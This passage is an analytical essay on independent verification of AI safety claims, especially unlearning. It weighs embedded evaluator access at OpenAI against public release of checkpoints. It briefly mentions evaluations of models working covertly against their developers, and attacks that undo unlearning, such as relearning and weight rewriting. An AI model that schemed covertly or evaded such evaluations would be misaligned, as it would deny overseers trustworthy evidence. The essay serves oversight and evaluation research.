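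For an unlearning claim, the final checkpoint is the right thing to examine, but deeper access would still help. A verifier who could see the company's unlearning data could match its format, which makes a relearning test stronger. They could also find out which other versions the company had trained and whether it picked the one that happened to resist relearning best.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out what embedding should involve. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it, including Stephen Casper and Florian Tramèr, whose work on audits and on broken defences came up earlier. On 16 November, about nine weeks after the pledges, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce (a research group that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internals of models). The table compares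 these agreements with the conditions.

| The Forum's condition | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have no owner, other significant business or results-based pay from the company | Uncertain for Goodfire, whose findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| Several organisations with different expertise, free to disagree openly | Four organisations with different tasks |
| Public methods, findings and terms, with time-limited redactions for a few purposes | Apollo may publish and explain its limits; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
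| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Hard to judge before an assessor publishes something unwelcome |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | No |

The announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, does mention checkpoints among the things assessors can use. Apollo gets selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, and tools and computing for its own tests. METR can sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Goodfire will analyse model internals. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

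Nobody had promised assessors a copy of the weights to take away, and these terms don't provide one. They also don't specify whether assessors may retrain a checkpoint. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may query intermediate versions. Only Goodfire's task clearly involves white-box work, and its main purpose is to help OpenAI debug its training. No assessor has the job of testing whether a model has lost knowledge. Apollo will assess four claims about models working covertly against their developers, including that training did not encourage this behavior and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it.

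### The argument over access

Critics immediately said that this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that nobody could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, a recently fired member of OpenAI's safety staff who had been its contact for two outside investigators. He said OpenAI had overpromised in September and was quietly walking the promise back. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

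A team of six from Apollo Research is to work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but agreed not to do so merely because the material looks bad.

In early December the two argued publicly. Alex Meinke, a senior researcher at Apollo, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole scope of the assessment as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that assessors had access to the largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly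 named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

That outcome would still be informative, because a published "we could not tell, because we were not allowed to see X" is better than a vague assurance. The right to say it is probably the most valuable term Apollo obtained. METR also has some freedom, since it sets its own priorities within the chosen run. The first phase is a real improvement on a few weeks of queries before launch, but it does not meet the Forum's fifth condition. That condition is the one that would let a verifier test an unlearning claim, because a company's employees can retrain its models.

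### Access that produces no evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a further problem in its title. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and produce nothing that would change a reader's mind. Readers need a test that the claim could have failed, and a report of the result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around such tests, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims.

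Unlearning claims are well suited to on-site testing. Before the evaluators arrive, the company could state publicly that after 10,000 steps of retraining, its model will score no more than five points above chance on held-out questions. The evaluators would choose the data and the training speed. The test would show whether the score stayed within that limit, and the company would find it hard to call the number confidential.

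MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has faced a similar question about material it withholds. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with jailbreaks and found that unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They withheld the attack prompts and code, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly to keep developers from training against the test. But they argue that restricting release should not stop independent scrutiny of a benchmark's claims, and that verification should not rest on the developer's word alone. They therefore keep the full record, including settings, outputs, scores and attacks, and open it to authorised auditors under controlled conditions, with timestamps to help settle disputes.

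Maple and colleagues wrote the principle for benchmark evidence, but it also applies to weights. A developer that withholds a checkpoint could preserve it with its test logs and give auditors access. The weak point is who authorises the auditors. By publication, outside scrutiny of the benchmark's attacks had included a review by one of MLCommons' own member organisations, which is far from a hostile examiner.

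Even solid evidence may change little. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports of outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

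These figures measure what companies document, which may be less than what they do. A company that quietly retrains a model after a bad report counts as not having responded. Still, a reader of an unlearning claim, like Casper and colleagues, can't credit a repair that nobody has disclosed. A supervised test should therefore come with an agreed next step, such as a date by which the company corrects the claim or the model and lets the same evaluators test again.

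### What publication gives that access does not

Apollo's six people will put in about 3,800 hours over four months, assuming a normal working week. The 339 participants in Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 spent a similar total, 3,700 hours, and only four of them got through every question. Six participants picked at random would have had about a 7% chance of including any of those four. Professional evaluators are far better than random volunteers and have much better access, so the comparison is unfair to Apollo, but it does show how much a test can depend on one person with the right idea. A company that selects a single team might not get that person. Using successive teams, chosen by someone other than the company, would reduce this problem without publishing anything.

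Publication also lets people use methods nobody discussed with the developer. Rosati and colleagues showed that the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* learn faster when their weights are rewritten in an equivalent form. They didn't need permission for that experiment because O'Brien and colleagues had released the checkpoints. An evaluator working to an agreed list of claims, tools and dates would have had to explain the idea and ask the developer for permission. Running the attack on company machines would also reveal it to the developer, unless the company switched off its logs, which the European Commission can now require during its own evaluations.

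Without publication, verifiers may also lose the chance to test the model later. Łucki and colleagues could show that RMU failed against stronger attacks than its inventors had tried because anyone could still download the checkpoint. An embedded team's access ends with its contract. The company may then delete the model, and nobody could test it against a better attack developed in 2029. Storing a copy of a trillion-parameter model costs only about $290 a year. The company could publish a hash of the weights, lodge an encrypted copy with a third party, and promise verifiers a new test every year or whenever someone publishes a relevant new attack. The copy would be a security risk for as long as it existed, and the company would presumably want to end the arrangement once public models had caught up.

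Anyone who breaks a downloaded model can publish the result the same day, but Apollo has to wait while OpenAI checks its report for confidential information. Mowshowitz quotes terms that allow redaction of evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can report what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and may explain how a redaction weakens the case. The evidence from a relearning test is only a few numbers, so a contract could forbid redacting the model's hash, the number of retraining steps, and the scores before and after retraining for the model and its control.
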